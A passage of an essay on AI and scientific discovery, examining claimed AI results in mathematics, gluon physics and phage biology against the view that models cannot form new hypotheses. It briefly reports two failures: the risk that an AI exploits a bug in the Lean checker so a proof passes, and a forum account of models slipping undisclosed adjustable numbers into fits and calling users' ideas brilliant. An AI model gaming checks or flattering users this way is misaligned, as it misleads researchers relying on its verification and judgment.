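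The committee also criticised OpenAI for not properly crediting the earlier work on which the construction rests, though its statement doesn't list that work. Tadeusz Bałaban's papers from the 1980s are an obvious candidate, since he showed that the grid version stays under control in a limited region as the spacing shrinks. If the model built on such papers, its achievement was to complete a programme that people had designed. Correct credits would be fair, and they would also help to answer the scientific question by making it easier to see which ideas are new.

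Douglas and colleagues also released everything else OpenAI had sent them, marked as unassessed. Critics had objected to the committee holding material back, and the committee decided that the physics community should first discuss the rules for such delays.

The accepted proof answers half of the prize problem. The other half, the mass gap, was still open in late November. The theory has a mass gap if every state other than the vacuum has more energy than the vacuum by at least some fixed amount Δ greater than zero. Since energy and mass are equivalent, this means that no particle in the theory can be arbitrarily light. Gluons have no mass, but in the real world they never appear alone, and computer simulations indicate that the particles they form are heavy.

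A proof that the theory exists doesn't settle the mass gap, because the two halves of the problem are difficult at different scales. As the grid shrinks, the force becomes weak, and mathematicians have good methods for weak forces. The mass gap depends on large distances, where the force is strong and those methods fail. The mass gap question is also the modern form of the problem that troubled Yang and Pauli, since a gap would explain why a theory that starts with massless particles produces no observable ones. The AI proof shows that the 1954 theory makes sense, but the old objection to it still has no rigorous answer.

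### What became of the Navier–Stokes result

Credit was an even bigger issue in September, when OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved another Millennium Prize problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The problem is whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can "blow up", with some quantity such as speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's model proved that it can blow up. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* called the equations "fatally flawed".

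According to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians can add an outside force to the fluid, such as gravity or a propeller, and some have used very irregular forces to make fluids behave strangely. The prize problem requires the force to be smooth. A blowup under an irregular force would be less surprising, because the irregularity could come from the force rather than the fluid.

The announcement came on 8 September. Hours earlier, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had described his dealings with OpenAI and his progress on the problem with Levent Alpöge, who had announced the Jacobian counterexample in July. Computational Complexity (2026) reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge were building on a programme begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Rumours spread about where OpenAI's proof had come from, and the company denied the allegations.

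OpenAI then published the paper and its Lean version. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that the published result is narrower than the announcement suggested and that OpenAI said it would not claim the prize. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution. The blowup result stands, but it is poor evidence that AI invented the approach, because even if OpenAI's model worked alone, a group of people was following a promising route to the same problem at the same time.

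### The Riemann hypothesis

The stronger Navier–Stokes solution got little attention because Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day. He had worked with Anthropic's model Claude to prove the hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859.

The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which for any number s above 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

When s is 2, the sum is π²/6, or about 1.645. Dunn Lab's *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (2026), a guide that Claude Fable 5.2 wrote for a laboratory at Yale, explains how the sum is related to primes. Every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way, so the sum over all whole numbers equals a product with one factor for each prime. Riemann extended the function to complex numbers. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. According to the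 hypothesis, all those other points have a real part of 1/2, which puts them on a vertical line.

The position of the zeros determines how evenly the primes are spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard formula for estimating their number is too high by about 130. To state the general rule, mathematicians use a weighted count. Each prime p contributes log p, and so does each of its powers. Up to 10, the numbers 2, 4 and 8 contribute log 2 each, 3 and 9 contribute log 3 each, and 5 and 7 contribute log 5 and log 7. The total is about 7.8. If ψ(X) is this total up to X, the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to

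|ψ(X) − X| ≤ C √X (log X)²

for some constant C. The primes may stray from their expected number, but by little more than the square root of X.

In the summer, an Anthropic employee had already asked an unreleased version of Claude to try the problem. It failed, but Anthropic reported progress on a related question, the proportion of the zeros that mathematicians can prove to lie on the line. Norman Levinson had shown in 1974 that more than a third do, and by 2026 the figure was 41.6 per cent. Claude raised it to 67.2 per cent. The later proof of the full hypothesis needed a different kind of argument, because even a result of 100 per cent would allow exceptions, as long as they became increasingly rare further up.

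### From finite fields to the integers

According to Alpöge, the argument descends from one that Sergei Stepanov found in 1969 for a simpler relative of the problem. That version involves counting the solutions of an equation, rather than primes, when only remainders on division by a prime p matter. With p = 5, for example, the equation y² = x³ + x + 1 has eight solutions. One expects about p solutions, and under the counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis, the actual number for equations of this kind differs from p by at most 2√p. Here the difference is 3 and the limit is about 4.5.

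Stepanov's idea was to construct a polynomial that is zero at every solution and has a high multiplicity there. The polynomial (x − 2)³, for instance, has a zero of multiplicity 3 at x = 2. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros when one counts each according to its multiplicity. If each of the N solutions has multiplicity at least m, then, roughly,

m × N ≤ D, so N ≤ D/m

and a good choice of polynomial makes this limit sharp. To make sure that a zero has multiplicity m, one checks that the polynomial's first m − 1 derivatives are zero there too.

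This doesn't carry over to the primes because one can't take the derivative of the number 7. Mathematicians had long known about this obstacle. Alpöge and Claude started from a simplified problem, in which they combined two quite different ideas, one of them new. This led them to theta lifts, an established operation that turns one highly symmetrical function into another with different symmetries. In the proof they apply theta lifts one after another, and each lift does the job of one extra degree of multiplicity.

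Alpöge says that he set this direction and found the right situation to compare with the toy problem, and that Claude then overtook him. As an example for other mathematicians, he chose Claude's suggestion that the chain for primes up to X should have √X links, which means a thousand theta lifts in a row for primes up to a million. Alpöge found this astonishing but added that, in hindsight, the length could hardly have been different. The multiplicity in Stepanov's method is also about the square root of p, so a mathematician who trusted the comparison completely could have inferred the length from the older proof. Few would have trusted it that far, since a thousand successive operations look like a reason to give up.

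Like Einstein in his step to light quanta, Claude took a formal resemblance seriously, though a person had largely set up the comparison. Zahavy could reply that this wasn't a jump, because Alpöge supplied the assumption and Claude worked out its consequences. But the length of the chain doesn't follow logically from the comparison. It was a guess about what would work, made before there was a proof. Like the Erdős disproof, it counts against the broad claim that language models can't produce new hypotheses.

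### Seventeen million lines

Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, not as an ordinary paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more than all the Lean code that people have ever written. The next day a group of independent mathematicians announced that several separate checking programs had accepted every step. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that the proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions.

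The difficulty that the Yang–Mills committee faced hardly arises for the Riemann hypothesis, because Lean's main library already contained a few-line statement of it, which a number theorist can quickly confirm is correct. The remaining worry is that an AI might have exploited a mistake in Lean itself. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns readers to run certain tests before trusting code that an AI wrote, partly because Lean had such a mistake earlier in the year. Several independently written checkers are very unlikely to all miss the same error.

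The checkers can't explain the proof. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that when Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, it passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". He expects other mathematicians to shorten the argument greatly. At the end of November, specialists therefore had no settled view of whether the proof contains important new concepts. The best candidate so far is the chain of theta lifts, which combines operations that already had names. Whether the chain deserves its own name will depend on whether it proves useful elsewhere.

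Yates thinks this may be mathematics' "Move 37", a reference to AlphaGo's move. Wolf's objection to that example applies here too, because the Riemann hypothesis, though a far harder question than how to win a game of Go, was also fixed in advance.

### New definitions and new axioms

Lean can check whether these proofs introduce new axioms. An ordinary Lean proof relies on the rules of the language and at most three further axioms. Two are technical rules about when things count as equal, and the third is the axiom of choice, which most mathematicians have accepted for about a century. A short command lists every axiom a proof uses, and the usual checks would reject a proof that added another. Any jump in a proof that passes must therefore be something other than a new axiom.

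A definition, by contrast, introduces a name for something that one could already describe. If "even" is defined as "divisible by two", one can replace the word with its definition throughout a proof and get a longer proof of the same theorem. The definition therefore doesn't make anything provable that wasn't provable before, whereas an axiom does. In a common modern version, Euclid's parallel postulate is that through a point not on a line there is exactly one parallel to that line. This can't be proved or disproved from his other axioms, and mathematicians who replaced the postulate discovered new geometries, which led to the curved spaces that Einstein used.

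Definitions are more than shorthand, because a proof that is easy to find with the right definitions may be far too long to find without them, even though it exists in principle. Suppose a₁ stands for x·x, a₂ for a₁·a₁, a₃ for a₂·a₂ and so on. Thirty short lines define a₃₀, but written out in full it contains more than a billion copies of x. Mathematicians rightly regard inventing a good definition as one of the most creative things they do, and if mathematics has a jump of its own, as Zahavy says, this is the most likely place for it.

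Whether an AI invented a concept can't be judged from the theorem alone, only from its proof. In the 1940s André Weil proved the counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite fields, such as the remainders modulo a prime, and rebuilt the foundations of algebraic geometry to do it. A quarter of a century later, Stepanov found an approach that needed little more than polynomials and their derivatives.

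The clearest report of such an invention concerns the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture is about long lists of conditions, each linking two unknowns so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. It says that it is infeasible in general to distinguish lists in which almost all the conditions can hold together from lists in which hardly any can. More precisely, it says the task is at least as hard as any in the large class of problems called NP. OpenAI released an AI proof on 6 October, along with hundreds of other results.

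Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for most of her career, began reading it that night. Proofs of this kind encode the value of each unknown as a long string of digits, so that checking only a few digits can reveal errors. The standard "long code" for k possible values lists the answer to every yes-or-no question about the value, which takes 2ᵏ digits. The "short code" keeps only some of the questions. In *The Mathocalypse*, her husband, Aaronson (2026), quotes messages in which she wrote that the AI proof uses neither code and "invents a completely new bizarre code". She also complained that the paper was impossible to read without help from an AI.

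This is good but not overwhelming evidence that a language model can introduce a new mathematical object and put it to important use. She was giving a first impression after one evening, and specialists already knew that a new code might help, since the short code had been an earlier attempt to improve on the long one. She still thought that a more natural code might work. But if a new definition counts as a jump in mathematics, this code has a better claim to be one than the towers of number fields in the Erdős disproof, which other people had already defined.

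Mathematicians also choose something like axioms in their everyday work. When they can't prove a promising statement, they often assume it and see what follows. Many theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and computer scientists assumed the Unique Games Conjecture to show that many problems are hard to solve even approximately. The AI proofs turned both into theorems. Computer scientists also relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that solving a certain kind of logical puzzle takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the puzzle's size. OpenAI presented a disproof of this hypothesis in its October announcement.

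These cases fit Zahavy's view that a machine can use or discard an assumption but can't come up with one. Riemann and Khot each proposed a conjecture that they couldn't prove but that guided the work of hundreds of people for years. None of the autumn's results includes a new conjecture of that kind from an AI, perhaps because nobody asked for one. OpenAI and Anthropic gave their models problems that everyone already considered important, since solving one would impress people without further argument.

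### Where the ideas and the checks came from

Lean gave the models a better error signal than Einstein had in 1907, but a limited one. It accepts or rejects each step, but it doesn't indicate that a plan involving a thousand theta lifts is more promising than one involving three, and a search could produce millions of valid steps that lead nowhere. For Yang–Mills theory, it also couldn't confirm that the theorem was the right one. The choice of strategy had to come from the model's judgement or a person's.

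Checking also filters what the public sees. Xena counts 722 papers in OpenAI's October collection, about 45 per cent of them with some Lean code. OpenAI retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a wrong sign. Three faulty papers out of 722 would be a remarkably good record, but few people had studied most of the others by then, and the count leaves out failed attempts.

People contributed very different amounts to these results. Khanna and his co-authors say they supplied almost none of the main ideas behind their algorithm. The Yang–Mills construction rests on earlier work that OpenAI failed to credit properly, and Buckmaster and Alpöge built on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's programme. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge had been preparing since he was a student by learning every tool he thought might be relevant. He recognised which comparison to pursue, and Claude worked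 out how far it extended. To help separate the two contributions, researchers could give the same version of Claude the toy problem without Alpöge's guidance and see whether it uses theta lifts, or give it only Stepanov's proof and see whether it finds the toy problem.

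## A formula for gluon scattering proposed by GPT-5.2

Zahavy based his argument on an episode in physics, so a new result in particle physics should test it more directly than a theorem does. In February, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) announced a result about gluons, the particles that carry the strong force. GPT-5.2 Pro, a publicly available model, proposed the central formula. In Harvard's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), the physicist Alex Lupsasca calls it "the first significant discovery in theoretical physics that is done by an AI". Lupsasca is not a neutral judge, since he was on leave from Vanderbilt University to work for OpenAI, but the formula was new and it holds up. How far it tests Zahavy's thesis depends on what the physicists had settled before they used the model.

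### Why these amplitudes were supposed to be zero

Quantum theory assigns a complex number, called an amplitude, to each possible outcome of a particle collision. The square of its size gives the outcome's probability. Physicists calculate amplitudes by drawing Feynman diagrams, which show the ways a process can happen, and adding up their contributions. A "tree-level" amplitude includes only the diagrams without closed loops. Even then, the number of terms for n gluons grows roughly as n!, which is over three million for ten gluons.

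The sum sometimes reduces to a far simpler expression. Every gluon has a helicity, plus or minus, which describes how it spins relative to its direction of travel. In 1986 Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor found a single-term formula for tree amplitudes in which exactly two gluons have minus helicity. If only one has minus helicity, a textbook argument gives an amplitude of zero.

The argument works by counting polarization vectors. Each of the n gluons has one, which describes how its field oscillates. The amplitude is a number, so each vector must be paired with another polarization vector or with a particle's momentum. With one minus gluon, physicists can write the vectors so that any two give zero when paired, so each must be paired with a momentum instead. The momenta come from the points where lines in the diagram meet, at most one from each point, and a tree diagram for n gluons has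 at most n − 2 such points. At least two vectors therefore can't be paired, so the amplitude is zero.

Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, found a gap in this argument. One can describe the momentum of a massless particle by two pairs of numbers, and from these build two kinds of bracket for any two gluons i and j, related by

(pᵢ + pⱼ)² = ⟨ij⟩[ij]

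The convenient choice of polarization vectors involves dividing by ⟨1a⟩, where 1 is the minus gluon and a is each of the others in turn, so it fails if those brackets are zero. In ordinary space and time, ⟨ij⟩ and [ij] always have the same size, so ⟨ij⟩ can't be zero unless [ij] is too. But in Klein space, which has two dimensions of space and two of time, every ⟨ij⟩ can be zero while the [ij] are not. Guevara and colleagues call this the half-collinear regime, and the amplitudes there are not zero.

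Such a collision can never be observed, because our universe has only one dimension of time. Physicists work in Klein space because it reveals structure in theories they already use. The case is therefore a less direct test than it first appears, since the formula could not be checked by experiment.

### From 32 terms to four factors

Lupsasca, a former student of the Harvard theoretical physicist Andrew Strominger, had invited him to OpenAI in January to try a difficult problem on its models. According to Harvard, Strominger chose one that had defeated his own group but that they understood well enough to state clearly. He, David Skinner and Alfredo Guevara already believed the amplitudes were not zero, and Guevara had worked out a very complicated expression for them. They had given it to ChatGPT the previous spring, and in Strominger's words "it just fumbled".

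Once one strips away the factors that express the half-collinear condition, the amplitudes depend only on signs. Let s(1,2) be +1 if the bracket [12] is positive and −1 if it is negative, and let s(1, 2+3) be the sign one gets after adding the momenta of gluons 2 and 3. For three gluons the stripped amplitude is just s(1,2). For four it is

½ [s(2,3) s(4,1) + s(1,2) s(3,4)]

The expression for five gluons has eight terms, and the one for six has 32. The physicists worked out both by hand. After the six-gluon expression, Guevara and colleagues write, "Clearly a more concise formula is needed!"

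GPT-5.2 Pro rewrote all four cases for a particular situation, in which the minus gluon comes in and all the others go out. Its version for four gluons is

¼ [s(1,2) + s(2,3)] [s(3,4) + s(4,1)]

This is no shorter than the original, and the two are equal only if s(1,2) = s(2,3) or s(3,4) = s(4,1). At least one of these equations always holds when a single gluon comes in and the rest go out, so the simplification depends on the physical situation as well as on algebra. The new form is shorter when there are more gluons. With six, four factors of this kind replace the 32 terms.

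The model then proposed a formula for any number of gluons:

Aₙ = the product of ½ [s(m, m+1) + s(1, 2+…+m)] for m = 2, 3, …, n − 1

A factor is +1 or −1 if its two signs agree and 0 if they differ, so a single disagreement makes the amplitude zero. The bracket of (a, b) with (c, d) is bc − ad. Suppose the incoming gluon has the pair of numbers (−3, −5) and the outgoing ones have (1, 0), (1, 2) and (1, 3), so that the pairs sum to zero. All four brackets in the formula are negative, so both factors are −1 and the amplitude is 1. Swapping the last two gluons makes [34] positive while [41] stays negative, so the amplitude becomes 0. The hand-worked expression gives the same results.

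### The proof and the checks

A second system worked on the problem for about 12 hours, came up with the same formula and proved it. OpenAI describes this system as an internal "scaffolded" version of GPT-5.2, meaning one with extra software around it.

The proof starts from the Berends–Giele recursion, a standard method that builds the amplitude for many gluons out of contributions from smaller groups. It first shows that a group of two or more gluons contributes nothing if all of them are outgoing. The group's contribution is a product of factors, one for each way of cutting the ordered list of gluons in two, and an argument about weighted averages shows that at least one factor must be zero. This leaves only the term in which each gluon forms a group by itself. That term is a product of factors, each of which equals a sign s if s matches a second sign t and zero otherwise. Each factor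 can therefore be written as ½(s + t), which gives the formula.

The physicists spent a week checking the solution by hand and writing the paper. They confirmed that the formula satisfies the recursion and several other requirements that aren't obvious from the formula itself. One is Steven Weinberg's soft theorem, which fixes how an amplitude reduces to the amplitude with one fewer gluon as a gluon's energy goes to zero. OpenAI calls the proof "formal", but the published version is an ordinary argument for human readers.

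The models therefore had a very good error signal. GPT-5.2 Pro could compare any guess with four exact answers, and the internal system could test each step against the recursion.

### Induction by the model, a suspicion from the physicists

Inferring a rule for all n from the cases of three, four, five and six gluons is induction. It is also compression of the kind Schmidhuber describes, because one short product replaces a growing list of expressions. Zahavy grants that machines can do both.

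Such a guess can easily be wrong. Straight lines joining every pair of points on a circle divide the disc into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one to five points. Continuing the pattern would give 32 for six points, but the maximum is 31. The gluon formula was guessed from four cases, so it needed the proof. Both the proof and the earlier simplification were deductions. Finding them may have taken ingenuity, but neither supplied a premise that the theory lacked.

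The best candidate for an abduction is the suspicion that the amplitudes were not zero. Guevara and colleagues mention a puzzle about self-dual Yang–Mills theory, a restricted version of the theory of gluons. Its tree diagrams should reproduce all the many complicated solutions of the classical theory, but they seemed to give almost nothing. Amplitudes wrongly set to zero would explain the difference. That explanation has the form of an abduction, but they present it as a possible consequence of their result and don't say it prompted their work.

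Either way, the suspicion came from people. Specialists already knew that the amplitude for three gluons was an exception to the textbook argument, and Edward Witten had discussed amplitudes of this type more than twenty years earlier. Nima Arkani-Hamed of the Institute for Advanced Study had been curious about them for about fifteen years. It would be informative to ask GPT-5.2, without internet access, whether tree amplitudes with a single minus gluon always vanish. If it found the gap in the textbook argument unaided, it would have taken the step that Strominger's group took for it.

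It is less clear whether a person or the model chose to concentrate on the case with one incoming gluon, because Guevara and colleagues don't say. The choice was important, since the short formulas hold only in that case. Choosing the conditions under which a problem becomes simple is more than spotting a pattern, but it isn't a new assumption about nature, and the whole result follows from a theory that physicists have used for decades. If the result is a jump at all, it is one in the looser sense needed for mathematics.

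### Reactions and the extension to gravity

Strominger said that for a moment he felt he was working with a creative person, but added that this was "all psychological". He thought his group might have found the trick the next day, or never. Nathaniel Craig, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, had no doubt that dialogue between physicists and language models can produce fundamentally new knowledge. Arkani-Hamed finds the search for simple formulas "fiddly", had long felt that computers might automate it, and considered this example especially well suited to AI. OpenAI published Craig's and Arkani-Hamed's comments with its announcement, so they were unlikely to be hostile, but Arkani-Hamed's description closely fits what the model did.

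The reservations concern the scope of the result. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) calls it genuinely new but asks how far the method generalises. In August, *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) repeated the standard conclusion that these amplitudes generically vanish beyond three particles, and described the new expressions as "distributional". This means that they are zero except at the special alignment, so the textbook argument still holds for typical momenta. Guevara and colleagues themselves write that the role of these amplitudes in the full theory is not yet understood, and that an even simpler formula may exist.

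A partial answer to Anthropic's question came in March with *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), which uses the same gap in the argument for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 Pro the gluon paper and asked it to construct the corresponding gravitational amplitudes. The calculations differ considerably, but the gluon paper had already said that the construction extends to gravitons, so the model received both the idea and a worked example. The new amplitudes also show how a symmetry that Roger Penrose found in classical gravity half a century ago acts on individual gravitons. Many physicists expect that symmetry to matter in a quantum theory of gravity, though the amplitudes are not such a theory.

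### After the calculations

By the autumn, AI systems could do most of the calculations that theorists knew how to set. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, collected 50 unpublished problems that take a leading specialist about a day each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to solve nearly 90 per cent of them. When Raju and his colleagues showed it the official answers to the rest, it insisted that the experts were wrong, and it was right about all but one, which was something of a trick question. Each correct answer took a single prompt and cost less than $3. Raju doesn't plan a second set because he thinks AI has reached the limit of the well-defined calculations that people can do.

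These problems tested whether a model can answer a question, but physicists disagree about whether models can come up with one. At a meeting that Physics World reported on in March, Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, said that asking questions was so far "100% our domain". Researchers in Estadão's *Físicos correm contra a IA para resolver mistérios do Universo* similarly say that machines lack the taste to choose worthwhile questions. Ginsberg also thought that a language model always gives the consensus answer, whereas the best physicists depart from it. Astra's dispute with Raju's experts is a counterexample, though only for calculations.

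In Guokr's *数学已被AI攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), a Chinese retelling of Kagan-Kans's article, none of the physicists interviewed credits AI with a major discovery in physics so far, but none rules one out soon, and their forecasts differ. Matthew Schwartz of Harvard, who runs hundreds of agents at once, expects AI to take most of the creative steps and write whole papers on its own by the summer of 2027. Scott Aaronson reports that some physicists he knows think their field is six to twelve months behind mathematics. Raju expects the current arrangement, in which AI calculates and people think, to last at least a few months and won't predict beyond that. Zahavy's word "structurally" implies an obstacle that would hold for every language model, but none of them describes one.

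Several of them think that the deepest problems in physics are of a different kind. Daniel Harlow of MIT says that nobody can hand him a computer-checked certificate for a theory of quantum gravity, which would reconcile general relativity and quantum mechanics where they conflict, because it isn't clear what the rules are. Harlow estimates that he has done about 95 per cent of the work on a problem by the time there is something to calculate (Ren Pingsheng, 2026, *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？*). That agrees well with Zahavy's view that the difficult part comes before the deductions.

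Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin thinks the difficulty is instead a shortage of experiments, since quantum gravity already has plenty of ideas. To observe quantum effects of gravity directly, physicists would need a machine about a million billion times more powerful than the Large Hadron Collider, the world's biggest accelerator. Marcela Carena, who heads the Perimeter Institute in Canada, likewise told the New York Times that a theory can be perfectly consistent and still fail to describe nature.

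If Karch is right, an AI could propose a new principle and nobody could tell whether it was good. Astronomers could at least test Einstein's principle, but only years after he thought of it. A lack of experiments therefore explains why a machine's idea might go unconfirmed, but not why a machine would fail to have the idea.

### The search for a new principle from an AI

The physicist Steve Hsu has made the boldest claim of this kind. In the podcast *Theoretical Physics With Generative AI*, he says that the main idea of a paper from late 2025 originated with GPT-5, and that *Physics Letters B* accepted the paper after peer review. The idea was to test proposed changes to quantum mechanics against the Tomonaga–Schwinger conditions, which ensure that a theory gives the same results however one divides space-time into successive moments. If Hsu's account is accurate, GPT-5 produced a useful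 test for other people's theories. That would count against the broad claim that models can't produce new hypotheses, although the principle behind the test dates from the 1940s.

In November 2026 Anthropic announced two results by Claude about black holes. One concerns a theoretical universe in which hot gas gives way to a black hole above a certain temperature. In 2003 physicists listed the calculations needed to show whether this change is sudden or gradual, but nobody had finished them. Several copies of Claude did the work separately, compared their answers and found that the change is sudden. The other result is an exact upper limit on the mass of the lightest black hole in a universe with two dimensions of space. Claude borrowed the method from the problem of packing spheres. Farmer calls this sort of connection between fields identity abduction, but physicists had already linked sphere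 packing to quantum gravity in 2019. In both cases people knew what they wanted to find out.

The physics blog 4gravitons describes another AI-assisted calculation as a significant next step in an existing research programme, and estimates that it cost someone around $1,000. The blog says this reveals little about whether AI can achieve breakthroughs that define a field. The same assessment fits most of these results.

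The closest thing to a new principle in 2026 is a proposal for quantum gravity that Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford who also works for OpenAI, posted on 25 November. He claims that it quantises gravity in four dimensions without assuming a fixed background space-time, and that it derives the entropy of black holes. Chandrasekaran is the only author. He credits GPT-6 Astra with contributing to several calculations and proofs, which took months of exchanges and about 400 million tokens. The basic approach is presumably his, although social media users announced that AI had discovered the theory of everything.

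Ren reports that other physicists also question whether the proposal works, because Chandrasekaran postpones or assumes the hardest steps. These include finding a physically reasonable quantum state, proving that the theory has the symmetries of general relativity, and constructing what it needs to reproduce general relativity on large scales. Einstein and Grossmann had trouble with a requirement like the last one in 1913.

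Proposals that nobody can easily test are multiplying. Ren cites a German physicist's count showing that papers on unified field theory on Zenodo, an open repository, have increased more than 300-fold in two years. One user of a forum for physics done with language models said that a model asked to check an idea would typically add an undisclosed adjustable number, fit the data suspiciously well and call the idea brilliant. A system that does this can't identify which of its proposals deserve eight years of work, even if one is as good as Einstein's.

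## Explanatory hypotheses in biology

Biologists can often test a proposed cause by growing cells in a dish and changing one thing, whereas physicists may wait decades to find out whether a new principle is right. Biology is therefore a good place to look for abduction by AI, because the output is a proposed explanation that an experiment can disprove. Biology also studies the material world, so Zahavy's view that an AI needs a simulated world to act in should apply here more than in mathematics.

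### Islands that steal tails

A bacteriophage, or phage, is a virus that infects bacteria. It typically has a head, or capsid, that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. Each tail fits only certain bacteria, so the tail largely determines which species the phage can infect.

Phage-inducible chromosomal islands (PICIs) are stretches of bacterial DNA that spread between cells with the help of phages. A PICI stays in a bacterium's chromosome until a "helper" phage becomes active in the same cell. It then copies itself and leaves in particles made partly from the phage's components. One family, the cf-PICIs, makes its own capsids but needs tails from phages. According to *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, these islands carry genes for virulence and antibiotic resistance between species that include *E. coli* and *Klebsiella pneumoniae*.

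José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London wanted to know why cf-PICIs turn up in such different bacteria. If an island depends on the tails of phages in its own cell, it should reach only the bacteria that those tails fit. Their experiments showed that cells release cf-PICI capsids without tails. As the microbial ecology blog post *Ay! Ay! Ay! A.I* explains, the capsids then use adaptor and connector proteins to attach to loose tails from other cells, including cells of other species. With a different tail, the island can enter a different kind of bacterium. The finding appeared in the journal *Cell* in 2025, according to Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections*.

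Before publishing the result, the group asked Co-Scientist, a Google system built on the Gemini language model, how cf-PICIs could spread across bacterial species. Within two days the system returned five ranked explanations. According to *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025), the top one was that cf-PICIs hijack the tails of diverse phages. The others concerned how the islands insert themselves into new genomes, how they enter cells, what helper phages and the environment contribute, and other routes such as conjugation, in which one bacterium passes DNA directly to another.

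Penadés was so surprised that he suspected someone had broken into his computer. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that he emailed Google to ask, and the company assured him that the system had not seen his results.

This inference is abduction as Peirce described it. It is surprising that the same islands appear in distantly related bacteria. That would be expected if the islands could use the tails of many phages, so there is reason to suspect that they can. The system reached this hypothesis from text, without a simulated bacterium to experiment on. The result counts against Zahavy's broad claim that generative AI can't produce new hypotheses, though how strongly depends on what the system had to work with.

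### The clue in the earlier papers

In 2023 the same group had reported that cf-PICIs use phage tails to spread. If tails determine the host and the islands take their tails from phages, only a small inference is needed to suppose that they take them from several kinds of phage. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," Penadés says in Kowatek's *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?*, a repost of a New Scientist article.

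But the group knew those papers better than anyone and hadn't taken the step. At the time, they thought that an island could use tails only from phages infecting the same cell. The article suggests that the AI may have found the answer because it missed this apparent limitation. Its success would then be due partly to ignorance, though of a useful kind. If the system had instead noticed that nobody had demonstrated the limitation, it would have been closer to Einstein questioning the difference between gravity and acceleration. One test would be to ask the system, before it answers, to list what the literature assumes about where the tails come from. Even then, Zahavy could point out that he already allows machines to discard an assumption.

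The earlier papers weren't enough for other systems to find the answer. The group gave the same background information to seven others, including OpenAI's deep research tool, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1, and none suggested an interaction between capsids and tails. Penadés says that some failed even when they were given the paper describing the answer. So the idea was not obvious to the models of early 2025. But *Ay! Ay! Ay! A.I* notes that Co-Scientist worked for days and the others for minutes, so the comparison doesn't show whether Co-Scientist produces better ideas or just had more time. Newer models may have been trained on the published answer, so nobody can now repeat the comparison cleanly with them.

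There is also some doubt about how exact the match was. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* says the hypothesis "precisely matched" the experimental finding, but the blog's author thought the system's output read more like a list of research directions. A suggestion to look at a wider range of tails is easier to get right than a claim that capsids and tails meet outside the cell. The group had overlooked that last detail, and it isn't in Gottweis and colleagues' summary of the AI's hypothesis.

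The five suggestions also cover most of the stages at which an island could cross between species, from acquiring a tail to settling in a new genome. A list like that was fairly likely to include the right stage, so the more impressive achievement is that the system put it first. It did so by holding a tournament. PsyPost's *Google’s AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* describes how one agent proposes ideas, another criticises them, and a third compares them in pairs and gives them ratings like those of chess players. In the chess system, a player with rating A should score, on average,

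1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

against a player with rating B. A lead of 200 points therefore means winning about three games in four. Other agents combine and revise the leading ideas, and the process repeats. No experiment affects the ratings. They record which ideas the language model prefers when it compares them, so Co-Scientist had much weaker feedback than a system that writes proofs in Lean.

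Penadés chose the problem because he knew the answer. Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* quotes him explaining that the group needed to set questions it had already explored in the laboratory. This was a sensible way to test the system quickly, but it meant that people who knew the solution wrote the question and selected the background material. The question specified which fact needed explaining, and noticing that fact was part of the group's discovery. A harder test would be to give the system the genomes in which cf-PICIs occur and ask whether anything about them is odd.

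One successful question can't establish a success rate either. Laboratories have many unpublished results, so a company could ask a few dozen laboratories to submit questions before anyone knew how the system would do. In the meantime, one of the system's lower-ranked ideas may provide more interesting evidence. Penadés said that his group had never thought of this idea and was now working on it. Nobody knew whether it was right when the system proposed it, so nobody could have put the answer into the question.

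### Robin's drug for a blinding disease

FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation, built a system that, unlike Co-Scientist, also analyses the results of experiments. *Robin* (Ghareeb and Chang, 2025) applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, which damages the centre of the retina and is a major cause of blindness in rich countries. The retinal pigment epithelium, a layer behind the retina's light-sensitive cells, swallows and digests the worn-out material that those cells constantly shed. Biologists call this swallowing phagocytosis.

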